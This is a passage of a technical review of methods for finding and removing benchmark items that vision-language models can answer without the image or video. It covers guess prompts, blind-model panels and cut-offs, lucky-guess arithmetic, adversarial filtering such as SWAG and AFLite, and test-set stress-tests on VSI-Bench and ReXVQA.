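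A filter that uses the guess prompt would therefore keep some questions that the same model can answer when the prompt doesn't mention the missing image. Asadi and colleagues point out that guess prompts are a common way to find questions that don't need an image, and that the designers of MicroVQA used one to remove language shortcuts. GPT-5.1 still answered 43.8% of MicroVQA's questions without images under the unchanged prompt. The designers' choice of prompt may be one reason, but GPT-5.1 is also newer than any model they could have used.

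A guess prompt can have the opposite effect on a model that tends to refuse. Video-MME, a general video benchmark, reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored less than 15% without the video, well below the 25% chance rate. When Zhang and colleagues told the same model that the video was unavailable, that it had to choose the most plausible option and that it must not refuse, it scored 41.4%. Video-MME had presented the low score as evidence that its questions required the video, but the score mostly reflected refusals.

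Designers who want to find as many text-answerable questions as possible could run both prompts and count refusals separately from wrong answers, but each extra run gives the model another chance to guess correctly by luck.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but that otherwise it behaves as if it had seen an image and can then draw on hidden patterns in the benchmark. They call this explanation inferential and leave testing it to future studies of the model's internal representations and training. *Mirage Probes* (2026) does part of that work by testing whether a model's internal activations reveal when an answer only appears to rely on the image.

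Simpler explanations are also possible. The guess prompt added a statement that the image was missing, a request for a guess and a request for a written reason. It also contradicted the earlier instruction to use the image. GPT-5.1 may have refused more often, or put less effort into questions once allowed to guess. Testing each added sentence separately, counting refusals and repeating the experiment with other models would help to distinguish these possibilities.

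Both prompts also named the benchmark. In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues found that adding the benchmark's name raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The name can't explain the difference between the two prompts, but the difference might be smaller or larger without it.

Ahmed and colleagues offer a mathematical account of what a model does when it has no image. Ordinary training never covers this situation, so they suppose that the model fills the gap with images that would be likely for the question and averages over them:

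p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

Here a is an answer, q is the question, v is an image, and p̂(v | q) is the probability the model gives to each image after reading the question. If those probabilities were accurate, the result would be p(a | q), the best possible prediction from the question alone, which a perfect guesser would also use. Imagining an image therefore cannot beat ideal guessing, so the higher score under the unchanged prompt implies that GPT-5.1, when told to guess, guesses less well than it could.

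### How far blind models agree

If every blind model answered the same questions correctly, the choice of twin would matter little. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Video-R1-260K, a collection of 263,071 training questions, of which 116,248 are about videos and 146,823 about images. Their counts for two of the models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, give the following table:

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B correct | Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrong | Total |
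|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini correct | 37,569 | 43,792 | 81,361 |
| GPT-5-mini wrong | 26,850 | 154,860 | 181,710 |
| Total | 64,419 | 198,652 | 263,071 |

The paper describes the agreement between the two models as high. Both models failed 154,860 questions, which is 68.7% of the questions that at least one of them failed. But each model failed most of the collection, so the expected overlap would be 56.4% even if their failures were unrelated.

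The overlap between the questions that the models answer correctly matters more for a filter, because those are the questions it deletes. At least one model answered 108,211 questions correctly, but both models did so on only 34.7% of these. A blind-only filter based on GPT-5-mini would delete 81,361 questions, and one based on Qwen would keep more than half of those. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, is 0.33.

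Some of this disagreement comes from the scoring. GPT-5-mini had one attempt at each question. Qwen had to answer multiple-choice questions correctly with the options in two different orders, but on other questions one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. The third model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, answered 9,374 of the questions that the other two had failed. The paper also reports 97% agreement between Gemini's own answers when the options are reordered.

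Frontier models can differ just as much. In the filtering experiment by Asadi and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions without images, while GPT-5.1 answered 456 and Gemini-2.5-Pro 468. If the models' results were independent, all three would have missed about 219 questions; they actually missed 240. The overlap was clearer on MMMU-Pro, where all three missed 428 questions, compared with an expected 251.

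Model families also differ in how much of their accuracy they keep without images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* reports that Gemma-3 kept about three quarters and InternVL3-9B about half on free-form questions from one training collection, where lucky guesses are rare.

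## Panels, cut-offs and lucky guesses

A blind model that guesses at random on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. Every filter based on correct blind answers therefore deletes some items whose text doesn't reveal the answer. How many it deletes this way depends on the number of options, the number of blind models, and the cut-off, which is the number of correct blind answers needed to delete an item.

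### What one correct blind answer is worth

Suppose the text gives away the answer to a share s of the items and the blind twin guesses among k options on the rest, which gives a blind score of s + (1 − s)/k. The share of its correct answers that it owes to the text, and not to luck, is

s / (s + (1 − s)/k).

If s = 30% of four-option items can be answered from the text alone, the blind score is 47.5%, and 63% of the correct answers come from the text. With s = 10%, the blind score is 32.5% and the share is only 31%. On 1,000 items with s = 10%, the blind-only rule would delete 325, of which 225 would be sound items that the model guessed correctly. The share of deletions that are mistakes is larger for better benchmarks because fewer of their items can be answered from the text.

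In the extreme case, a flawless benchmark, the text never helps and every deletion is a mistake. Let the full model be right with probability a, and let the twin guess. If the two are independent, so that the full model does equally well whether or not the twin happens to guess right, both are correct on a share a/k of the items. The joint rule deletes that share. The full model's score on the remaining items is

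(a − a/k) / (1 − a/k) = a(k − 1)/(k − a).

For a = 0.9 and k = 4, the joint rule deletes 22.5% of the items and lowers the full model's score from 90% to 87.1%. The blind-only rule deletes 25% but leaves the score at 90%, because it removes the same proportion of the full model's right and wrong answers. The table shows the results for other numbers of options.

| Options | Joint rule deletes | Full model's score afterwards | Blind-only rule deletes | Full model's score afterwards |
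|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.0% | 81.8% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 22.5% | 87.1% | 25.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 18.0% | 87.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 9.0% | 89.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |

The joint rule costs a middling model more. A full model that starts at 50% on four-option items falls to 42.9%.

Real models are unlikely to be exactly independent. When the full model cannot make out the image, it may make the same guess as its twin. Suppose it can answer 86.7% of four-option items and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of 90%. If its guesses always match the twin's, the joint rule deletes 25% of the items and leaves a score of 86.7%. With accuracies of 90% and 25%, the share of items both models answer correctly must lie between 15% and 25%, however their answers are related, so the formula cannot be far wrong for a strong full model.

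### Adding more blind models

A panel finds more of the items that some model can answer from the text, but it also gets more chances to be lucky. If a filter deletes whatever at least one of M independent guessers gets right, the share of sound items it deletes is

1 − (1 − 1/k)^M.

*DatBench* gives this formula as one of its reasons for distrusting multiple-choice questions. The losses grow quickly:

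| Guessers | 2 options | 4 options | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 57.8% | 48.8% | 27.1% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 90.0% | 83.2% | 57.0% |
| 27 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.2% |

The row for three guessers applies to any filter that deletes an item when at least one member of a panel of three answers it correctly, as B-Clean does when it compares three models. Under the joint rule, three guessers would delete 52.0% of four-option items and lower a full model's score from 90% to 79.2%.

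Under the blind-only rule, these losses leave the expected score unchanged, but they shrink the benchmark and change its mix of questions. If a benchmark is half yes/no questions and half five-option questions, filtering with three guessers would reduce the yes/no share to 20%.

With a higher cut-off, lucky guesses cause fewer deletions, but the filter misses some real shortcuts. The next table is for a panel of eight models and four-option items. We assume that every model guesses in the middle column, and that a text cue gives each model a 60% chance of answering correctly in the right-hand column.

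| Correct answers needed to delete | Sound items deleted | Items with a text cue deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 63.3% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 32.1% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 59.4% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 31.5% |

These figures again assume that the models guess independently, and here the assumption matters much more. If all eight models had the same habits and always picked the same option, they would all be right on the same quarter of the sound items, and every cut-off would delete that 25%. With shared habits, a low cut-off therefore deletes fewer sound items than the table shows, and a high cut-off deletes far more.

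### Cut-offs close to the guessing average

Many later filters are modelled on the one used to build MMStar in 2024. The MMStar paper, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, used a panel of eight text-only models: GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and six open models with at least 20 billion parameters. The filter kept an item if at most two of the eight answered it correctly.

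Eight guessers get a four-option item right twice on average, so this cut-off equals the average score from guessing. Pure guessing would have removed 32% of the 22,401 items, which came from six existing benchmarks. The filter removed 48%. If each item was either a pure guess or certain to be deleted, about half of the deletions came from lucky guesses. However, the chance rate on the source benchmarks was somewhat lower than 25%, and at 20% the lucky share drops to about a quarter.

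The loss mattered little for MMStar because the pool was large. Three experts made the final selection from the surviving items, checking that each one needed its image. They also chose items with a spread of difficulty, measured by how many of 16 full models had answered each item correctly. The finished benchmark has 250 items for each of six abilities.

The same paper estimated how common text-answerable items were using a much stricter standard, counting only those that at least six of the eight models answered correctly. These items made up 57.2% of ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and 46.2% of AI2D. Independent guessing on four-option questions would produce 0.4%, so luck can't account for these figures, although habits the models share could explain part of them.

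On the finished MMStar, the paper tested 22 text-only models, and the best scored 26.4%, against a chance rate of 24.6%. Eight of these models did the filtering, which partly explains their low scores. Eight guessers who repeated their answers would score only 16.4% on the items they had let through, and the actual eight averaged 19.4%. The other 14 models averaged 20.2%, which is better evidence, but none of them had more than 13 billion parameters, and some, such as Qwen-7B with 7.2%, probably failed to give usable answers.

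A panel gave a clearer result on reading comprehension. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) gave three models the four-option questions from QuALITY, a benchmark about long passages, without the passages. It dropped a question when at least two of the three models answered correctly. Guessing would have removed 15.6% of the 3,972 questions, but the filter removed 49.7%. All three models were right on 28.8%, where guessing predicts 1.6%. By the same rough calculation as for MMStar, fewer than one in five of the deletions were due to luck. The filter was still imperfect, since Qwen3-8B, a held-out model, scored 33% on the remaining questions without the passages, above the 25% expected from guessing.

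*DatBench* had the hardest version of the problem because it ran a panel of 27 vision-language models without images. It set a separate cut-off for each dataset. For most open-ended questions, it deleted an item if even one model answered correctly, reasoning that a model would rarely guess the exact wording. The cut-offs were higher for multiple choice and counting. For example, the cut-off was four models for CountBench, where most answers are small numbers, and eight for RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. The designers chose the cut-offs by looking for bends in the curve of blind successes and allowing for known biases. The filter removed 254,146 of 471,120 items, or 54%.

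For four-option questions, the paper's rule of thumb is to delete an item when more than ⌊0.25 × N⌋ of N models answer it correctly, which means more than 6 of 27. But 27 models guessing at random average 6.75 correct answers per item, so this rule would delete 52.9% of sound items. Raising the cut-off to more than eight would still delete 21.4%. The cut-off has to be well above the guessing average because about half of all sound items score above that average by chance.

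The losses may have been much smaller. DatBench's spatial category consists almost entirely of multiple-choice questions from the MME-RealWorld benchmark, for which the cut-off was a single model. Twenty-seven independent guessers would have removed nearly all of these 7,698 questions. The filter removed at most 1,606 (21%), so the models cannot have been guessing independently under ordinary scoring. One possible reason is circular evaluation, which DatBench uses for questions that have to stay multiple-choice. Each question is asked once for every rotation of its options, and the model gets credit only if it is right every time. A guesser passes a four-option question once in 256 tries, and at least one of 27 guessers passes about 10% of the time. If the blind runs used this scoring too, the cut-off of six would have removed almost no sound questions.

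### Averages, and the problem of yes/no questions

Yuan and colleagues used the panel's average accuracy instead of a count of models, with limits of 80% for yes/no questions and 50% for others. Each of their five models answered every question eight times, giving 40 answers per question.

If all 40 answers were independent random guesses, a four-option question would exceed the 50% limit about once in 5,700 cases. The same limit would be useless for yes/no questions, since it would delete 44% of the sound ones. An 80% limit would delete about 1 in 47,000 sound yes/no questions.

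However, eight answers from one model are not independent. If each model repeated its first answer every time, the 40 answers would amount to five guesses. The filter would then delete 10.4% of sound four-option items and 3.1% of sound yes/no items because of lucky guesses. The true loss probably lies between this case and the case where all answers are independent. Even a 10.4% loss would explain only part of the 40.7% that the filter removed.

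*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* used an average blind score of two thirds as the limit for all question types, and 84,416 of the 386,324 items reached it. The panel was about a dozen models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families, each answering once. If 12 models guessed independently, the limit would delete 0.3% of sound four-option items but 19.4% of sound yes/no items.

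The result for POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object appears in an image, suggests the models were far from independent. The filter marked exactly 4,500 of POPE's 9,000 questions as answerable without the image. This would happen if half the correct answers were "yes" and half were "no", and most of the panel gave the same answer to every question. If so, the blind models had found no clues in the text, and the filter deleted every question with one answer and kept every question with the other. A model could then score 100% on the rest by always giving the remaining answer. Comparing the balance of correct answers before and after filtering would reveal this kind of damage.

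The choice of cut-off can matter more than anything else about a filter. Both large filters were applied to the same 214,354 questions from VQA-v2, the dataset that Goyal and colleagues built from pairs of similar images. DatBench, which deletes a question if even one of its 27 models answers it correctly, removed at least 71% of them. The filter with the two-thirds limit removed 28%. The panels of models also differed, but many VQA-v2 questions have yes/no answers, and DatBench deletes such a question whenever one model says "yes" and another says "no", because one of them must be right.

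### Asking again with the options shuffled

Repeating a question helps tell a guess from a known answer only if the model guesses afresh each time. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that such a model, choosing among five options, would be right ten times out of ten only about once in 10 million cases. A model that guesses once and sticks to that option is right all ten times on one question in five.

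Shuffling the options deals with one source of this stubbornness, a preference for a position or letter, because a model that always picks the first option will be right only when the correct answer is there. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal exam questions, does this systematically by putting the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy in each arrangement equals its probability of choosing the position that holds the correct option. These four probabilities add up to one, so its average accuracy is exactly 25%, whatever its position preferences. Any average above that must come from the content of the options.

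Shuffling the answer options does not remove a blind model's preference for certain content. If the model always answers "white" when asked the colour of a car, it will choose "white" in any position and will seem to know the answer whenever the car is white. An evaluator cannot distinguish this habit from a real shortcut on a single item, and can only check whether it beats the chance rate across many similar items.

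Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *CaptionQA* to test whether an image caption contains enough information to replace the image. They had models write a large pool of multiple-choice questions, then ran Qwen2.5-72B on each question ten times, with shuffled options and without the image. The prompt told the model that it could not see the image and had to answer with a single letter. They discarded a question if the model's accuracy was above a set limit. This limit was slightly higher than chance and depended on the number of options.

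Ten runs give much better evidence than one, but a limit near chance throws most of the advantage away. For a model that guesses afresh each time among four options, the share of sound questions deleted would be:

| Correct answers out of ten needed to delete | Sound questions deleted |
|---|---|
| 3 | 47.4% |
| 4 | 22.4% |
| 5 | 7.8% |
| 6 | 2.0% |

A filter that deletes any question with at least four correct answers out of ten loses almost as many sound questions as a filter based on a single run, but it catches more questions with weak text cues. This may be acceptable for designers who can easily generate new questions, and Yang and colleagues still had 33,027 after all their checks. It would be a poor choice for a benchmark whose questions took experts hours to write.

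A model's overall score can stay stable while the questions it answers correctly change from run to run. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) ran Gemini 3.6 Flash five times without the video on each of six video benchmarks and found that its scores varied little, even where it was mostly guessing. On 1,000 four-option questions, a pure guesser's score has a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points, although it gets a different set of questions right each time. To filter individual questions, an evaluator has to compare the runs question by question.

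### Asking for an open answer

The other remedy is to remove the options, so the model has to produce the answer itself. *DatBench* did this wherever it could, and used a language model to judge whether each answer matched the reference. On AI2D, average accuracy with the images fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. Not all of that drop comes from removing lucky guesses, because a model can also use the options to work out what kind of answer is expected and to rule out implausible ones.

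Some questions can't be converted because they depend on their answer options. "Which of the following" makes no sense without a list, and in some visual puzzles the options are pictures. DatBench also kept the options for counting questions about very crowded scenes, because the aim was to tell tens from hundreds and an exact number would have been ambiguous.

Lucky guesses are rarer on open-ended questions, but they still happen. Colours and small numbers are easy to guess. A lenient grader may also accept a partly correct answer, which is why DatBench raised its cut-off to five models for one text-reading dataset. A larger panel makes it more likely that at least one model guesses correctly. If 27 models each had an independent 5% chance of guessing an answer, the chance that at least one got it right would be about 75%.

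*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, published in October 2026, combines open answers with repeated runs. GPT-6 Astra attempted the 522 tasks blind three times. Deleting every task it passed at least once would remove 67 tasks (12.8%), filtering on a single run would remove about 6.6%, and deleting only the tasks it passed every time would remove 4 (0.8%).

The paper attributes most of the passes to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it. The numbers fit this explanation. A model that guessed at random on 77 such questions and failed all the others would pass about 67 at least once and about 10 every time. GPT-6 Astra had fewer consistent passes, so there is little sign that it found answers in the text. The test may understate what the model could have guessed, because the blind run's system prompt told it to admit when it lacked information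 and not to guess.

Requiring three correct answers has a drawback too, because it can keep questions that a model can guess from the wording. One question asked what had most likely created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. The wording strongly suggests a flood or mudslide, and the blind model gave that answer on its first attempt, adding invented details about uprooted trees and broken logs. It failed at least one of the other two attempts, so a filter that required three correct answers would have kept the question.

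## Training a blind model on the benchmark's own text

A panel of blind models finds only the shortcuts that its members can already use. If a question mentions Roland Garros, a language model can name the sport from general knowledge. General knowledge is much less help in predicting that "2" is the usual answer to VSI-Bench's counting questions, because that depends on how the designers built the benchmark. A model has to learn it from other items in the benchmark or from similar data.

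Brown and colleagues found many patterns of this kind. CV-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about images, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. A keyboard or clothes were the correct answer whenever they were among the options. In VSI-Bench's questions about the order in which objects appear in a video, a clock came fourth in all 50 correct answers that included one.

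A blind model that hasn't been trained on a benchmark has no information about which answers are common in it. Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only language model, scored 25.0% on VSI-Bench without this training, while always giving the most common answer scores 34.0%. A filter based on that model would leave in many items that a model could answer from the text after some training.

### Adversarial filtering

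The idea of training models to find a dataset's weak points comes from research on text. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, built 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a scene. In one of them, a woman takes a seat at a piano, and the correct ending has her put her fingers on the keys. Most of the correct endings came from real video captions, while a language model wrote the wrong ones. Machine-written text has a recognisable style, so a classifier might pick out the real ending without reading the beginning of the scene. The researchers used a procedure called adversarial filtering to prevent this:

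1. The language model writes 1,023 wrong endings for each scene, and the program assigns nine of them to the question.
2. The program trains simple classifiers on 80% of the questions to recognise real endings by their style, such as their length and choice of words.
3. In the other 20%, it takes wrong endings that the classifiers found easy to reject and replaces up to two per question with more convincing ones.
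4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with new random splits until the classifiers stop doing well.

The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to almost the chance rate. Crowd workers then checked the endings, leaving four options per question. The best model in the paper scored 59.2% on the finished dataset, and a majority vote of five workers scored 88%. But a model that read only the endings still scored about 43%, compared with 25% for guessing. It used word representations from a larger language model, which the filtering classifiers lacked, so some clues evidently remained for stronger models.

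BERT, a much stronger language model that Google released a few months later, scored 86.3% on SWAG, nearly as high as the workers. The same research group reported in *HellaSwag* (2019) that BERT scored about 75% when it saw only the endings. The group built HellaSwag to replace SWAG, using a better text generator and BERT as the filtering classifier.

HellaSwag also turned out to contain shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on answer options without the questions. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset that other researchers had selected to reduce HellaSwag's flaws. GoldenSwag had looked like an improvement because models without this training scored lower on it than on HellaSwag when they saw only the options.

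### AFLite: deleting the most predictable items

SWAG's procedure needs a large supply of replacement answers. AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", works on an existing dataset and only deletes items. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on several datasets, including SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which hypothesis-only classifiers had done so well. On SNLI, it works as follows:

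1. Train a language model, RoBERTa, on 10% of the items and set those items aside. Use the trained model to turn every other item into a list of numbers.
2. Draw 50,000 items at random, train a simple linear classifier on their numbers, and let it predict the labels of the remaining items. Do this 64 times with different random draws.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
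4. Delete the 10,000 items with the highest scores, leaving out any with a score below 75%.
5. Return to step 2 with the items that are left, and stop when fewer than 10,000 qualify for deletion.

Le Bras and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, where they knew which items contained a shortcut. They generated points in two classes that no straight line could separate, then added a shortcut to 75% of the points that let a linear classifier tell the classes apart. On four such datasets, the linear classifier scored 74 to 84% before filtering and 51 to 53% afterwards, which is close to guessing. A more flexible classifier, which could learn the real boundary between the classes, still scored 71 to 91% after filtering.

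On SNLI, filtering reduced the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Little of this drop came from the smaller training set, because RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random sample of the same size. A version that read only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. This is still well above the one in three expected from random guessing, but part of the excess may be because the filtered data contained many more neutral pairs than contradictions, which makes "neutral" a better guess.

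Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may delete items that are simply easy. AFLite's classifiers use both sentences, so an item can get a high predictability score either because it contains a shortcut or because its meaning is obvious. A blind model avoids this confusion because its correct answers cannot depend on the input withheld from it.

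### Stress-testing a test set

The method that Brown and colleagues propose, the test-set stress-test, applies the same idea to a blind model:

1. Split the test set into k parts. The paper uses five.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions, answer options and reference answers in all parts but one.
3. Give the model the questions in the remaining part and record the probability it assigns to each reference answer. This probability is the item's bias score, s(x).
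4. Repeat with a different part left out each time, until every item has a score.

Each model answers only items that it did not train on, despite the phrase "train on the test set" in the paper's title. A high score must therefore come from what the model knew beforehand or from patterns that the test items share with the training items. For a benchmark the size of VSI-Bench, the whole procedure takes about 20 minutes on four A100 GPUs.

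The bias score also reduces the problem of lucky guesses. A well-calibrated model would give a four-option item without any text cue a score of about 0.25, whether or not it picked the right option, so the designer could set the deletion threshold safely above that. But a model trained on a few thousand questions may be overconfident, and some sound items will still get high scores.

Brown and colleagues ran the test on four benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B:

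| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1% | 73.4% | 33.3 points |
| VSI-Bench | 25.0% | 56.4% | 31.4 points |
| MMMU (validation set) | 34.9% | 43.5% | 8.6 points |
| Video-MME | 35.3% | 41.7% | 6.4 points |

The increases are largest for CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, which generate their questions from templates. Knowing the most common answers would be enough to score 43.1% on CV-Bench and 34.0% on VSI-Bench. This explains 3 of the 33.3 points gained on CV-Bench and 9 of the 31.4 gained on VSI-Bench, so most of the improvement came from more specific patterns. The model learned much less from MMMU and Video-MME, where people or language models wrote the questions.

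How the designer splits the test set matters, because a copy of a test item in the training parts gives away its answer. This problem may have affected Chandak and colleagues' result on MMMU-Pro. After training on half of the data, their model scored 51% on the other half from the answer options alone, against a chance rate of 10%. But they pooled two versions of the same questions, one as text and one as screenshots. Unless the split kept the two copies of each question together, about half of the test items had a copy in the training half. A model that memorised those copies and guessed on the rest would score about 55%.

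VSI-Bench could have a milder form of the same problem. It has about 18 questions for each of its 288 rooms, and a model might recognise a room from an unusual combination of objects. Keeping all questions about a room in the same part would prevent this.

### Finding out what the blind model learned

A language model's scores show which items are predictable but not why. Brown and colleagues therefore also built a version with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The designer chooses its input features, such as the objects in the question and how often each was the right answer in the training parts. The forest runs in minutes without a graphics processor but needs questions with a regular structure, so the researchers used it only on the two template-based benchmarks.

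For VSI-Bench's questions about object size, the forest relied almost entirely on one feature, the average size of that type of object in the training parts. Dishwashers had the highest bias scores. Their average size was 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so a model could answer accurately without measuring anything in the video. Ceiling lights, with an average of 72 cm and a standard deviation of 56 cm, had low scores. Whether knowing the usual size of a dishwasher should count as a shortcut is debatable, but designers can use the result to drop objects of nearly constant size or look for unusual examples.

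The two versions find different patterns. The random forest scored 75.5% on CV-Bench, slightly more than the language model's 73.4%, but only 43.5% on VSI-Bench, where the language model scored 56.4%. Brown and colleagues treat such scores as a lower bound, since a better model might find more patterns.

### Deleting in batches

Brown and colleagues clean a benchmark with a procedure they call iterative bias pruning. It calculates s(x) for every item, deletes a small batch of the highest-scoring items, and trains new models on the remaining items to recalculate their scores. It stops when no score exceeds a set limit or when it has deleted as many items as the designer allows. For some question types, the program samples items or balances categories instead of deleting strictly the highest-scoring items.

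An example shows why the scores need recalculating. Suppose a designer wants to delete 40 questions from a benchmark of 100 counting questions. The answer is "2" for 50 of them, "3" for 30 and "4" for 20, and the questions contain no other clues. A trained blind model will give these answers probabilities of about 50%, 30% and 20%, so every question whose answer is "2" has the highest bias score.

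| | Answer "2" | Answer "3" | Answer "4" | Best possible blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% |
| 40 deleted using the original scores | 10 | 30 | 20 | 50% |
| 40 deleted in small batches with new scores | 20 | 20 | 20 | 33% |

If the program keeps using the original scores, all 40 deletions come from the "2" group. The most common answer is then "3", and a blind model that learns this will do as well as before. When the program recalculates the scores after each batch, it stops deleting only from the "2" group once that group has shrunk to 30 questions. It then deletes from both of the larger groups until all three are the same size.

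Le Bras and colleagues observed a similar effect on SNLI. When they used one model to delete the same number of items in a single pass, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining items, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure. This comparison does not isolate the effect of recalculating, because the full procedure also averaged the predictions of many classifiers.

### The filtered VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues used the random forest's scores to produce VSI-Bench-Debiased. The paper's appendix reports 937 deletions from 3,056 questions, far fewer than the 2,768 deletions in the released dataset. They tested LLaVA-Video-7B on the original and filtered benchmarks, before and after training the model on 10,000 additional questions. These questions used the same templates as VSI-Bench but came from other rooms.

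| Model | Version | With video | Blind score | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | Original | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 points |
| As released | Filtered | 31.3% | 20.3% | 11.0 points |
| After training | Original | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 points |
| After training | Filtered | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.6 points |

(The last gain is the paper's figure; subtracting the rounded scores gives 16.7.) Filtering barely changed the gain of the model as released, which had not learned the benchmark's patterns, but clearly changed the gain after the model had learned them in training.

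The filter left many of these patterns in place. Training raised the blind score by 18.8 points on the original benchmark and by 11.7 points on the filtered one, so more than 60% of the improvement remained. One likely reason is that the filter used the random forest, which had found far fewer patterns in VSI-Bench than the language model had. Filtering with the language model's scores might have removed more, but the paper does not report that experiment.

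A more laborious solution is to rewrite the questions, as *ReVSI* (2026) does. It re-annotates the objects in 381 rooms by hand, leaves out objects of nearly constant size, and adds counting questions whose answer is "1" or a total across two kinds of object. These changes weaken the patterns but do not eliminate them. On counting questions, always giving the most common answer scores 62.1% on VSI-Bench and 52.2% on ReVSI, including partial credit for near misses. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) and *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) both use ReVSI as their main test but still report VSI-Bench scores.

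### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

Training a blind model can also show how high a developer who optimises for a benchmark might score using text patterns alone. Asadi and colleagues did this with ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from the public training set without the images. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the benchmark.

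On the held-out test set, this model outscored all the frontier models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, although it had never received an X-ray.

A model that can see the X-rays also beat the radiologists' average. *ReXVQA* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, scored 83.8% on a sample of 200 cases, while three human readers scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. The text-only model was also trained on 100,000 questions in the benchmark's style. Its result is strong evidence that ReXVQA scores can rise without any ability to read X-rays, but it does not show how much the other models relied on the text.

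Asadi and colleagues include this kind of training as an optional step in B-Clean. The evaluator trains a text-only model on the questions that B-Clean has already deleted and on the benchmark's training set, if there is one, and then deletes any remaining questions that this model answers correctly. About a quarter of the sound four-option questions would again be deleted because of lucky guesses. The researchers did not use this step in their own filtering experiment.

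### Do the evaluated models use these patterns?

A model can learn patterns from a test set that other models may not use. A vision-language model that has never trained on VSI-Bench may not have learned that "2" is the usual answer, and may count the chairs in the video correctly. In that case, deleting those questions would remove valid evidence of its ability. Chandak and colleagues accept that models do not always exploit such shortcuts when they have the whole question.

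Brown and colleagues answer with the experiment on LLaVA-Video-7B, in which training on 10,000 similar questions raised the model's blind score on VSI-Bench by 18.8 points and its score with the video by 20.4. Nearly all of the apparent progress was therefore possible without the video. This shows that a model can learn the patterns from ordinary training data, without access to the test set, but not that it would learn all of them. LLaVA-Video-7B's blind score of 44.7% was lower than the 56.4% that Qwen2.5-7B reached by training on the test set. The models differ, but some of the gap may come from patterns found only in the test questions, which would not help a developer who has not trained on them.

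*ReVSI* tests more directly what models do when there is nothing to count. It takes 997 counting questions and either removes every video frame that shows the objects to be counted or replaces the whole video with black frames, so the correct answer is always zero. The table gives the share of correct answers for some models.

| Model | Objects removed | Black video |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0% | 99.2% |
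| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.3% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.5% | 100.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| VST-7B-SFT, trained on spatial questions | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Spatial-MLLM-4B-820k, trained on spatial questions | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The objection is therefore much stronger for some models than for others. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL almost never invented a count for a black video. InternVL3.5 consistently answered "2", as a model would if it relied on the usual answer. The models trained specifically on spatial questions did worst, and most of them had learned from data made in much the same way as VSI-Bench. A model that answers zero for a black video may still rely on the usual answer when the objects are visible but hard to count. The results with the objects removed are harder to interpret, because a model may mistake another object for the one in the question.

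The same specialised models improved much less on the rewritten questions. Before spatial training, the model behind VST-7B-SFT scored about 37% on counting in both benchmarks. Afterwards it scored 72.0% on VSI-Bench but 35.4% on ReVSI. Learned answer patterns are a plausible explanation for the gap, though ReVSI also corrected many wrong reference answers, which may have lowered the score of a model that had learned from similar errors.

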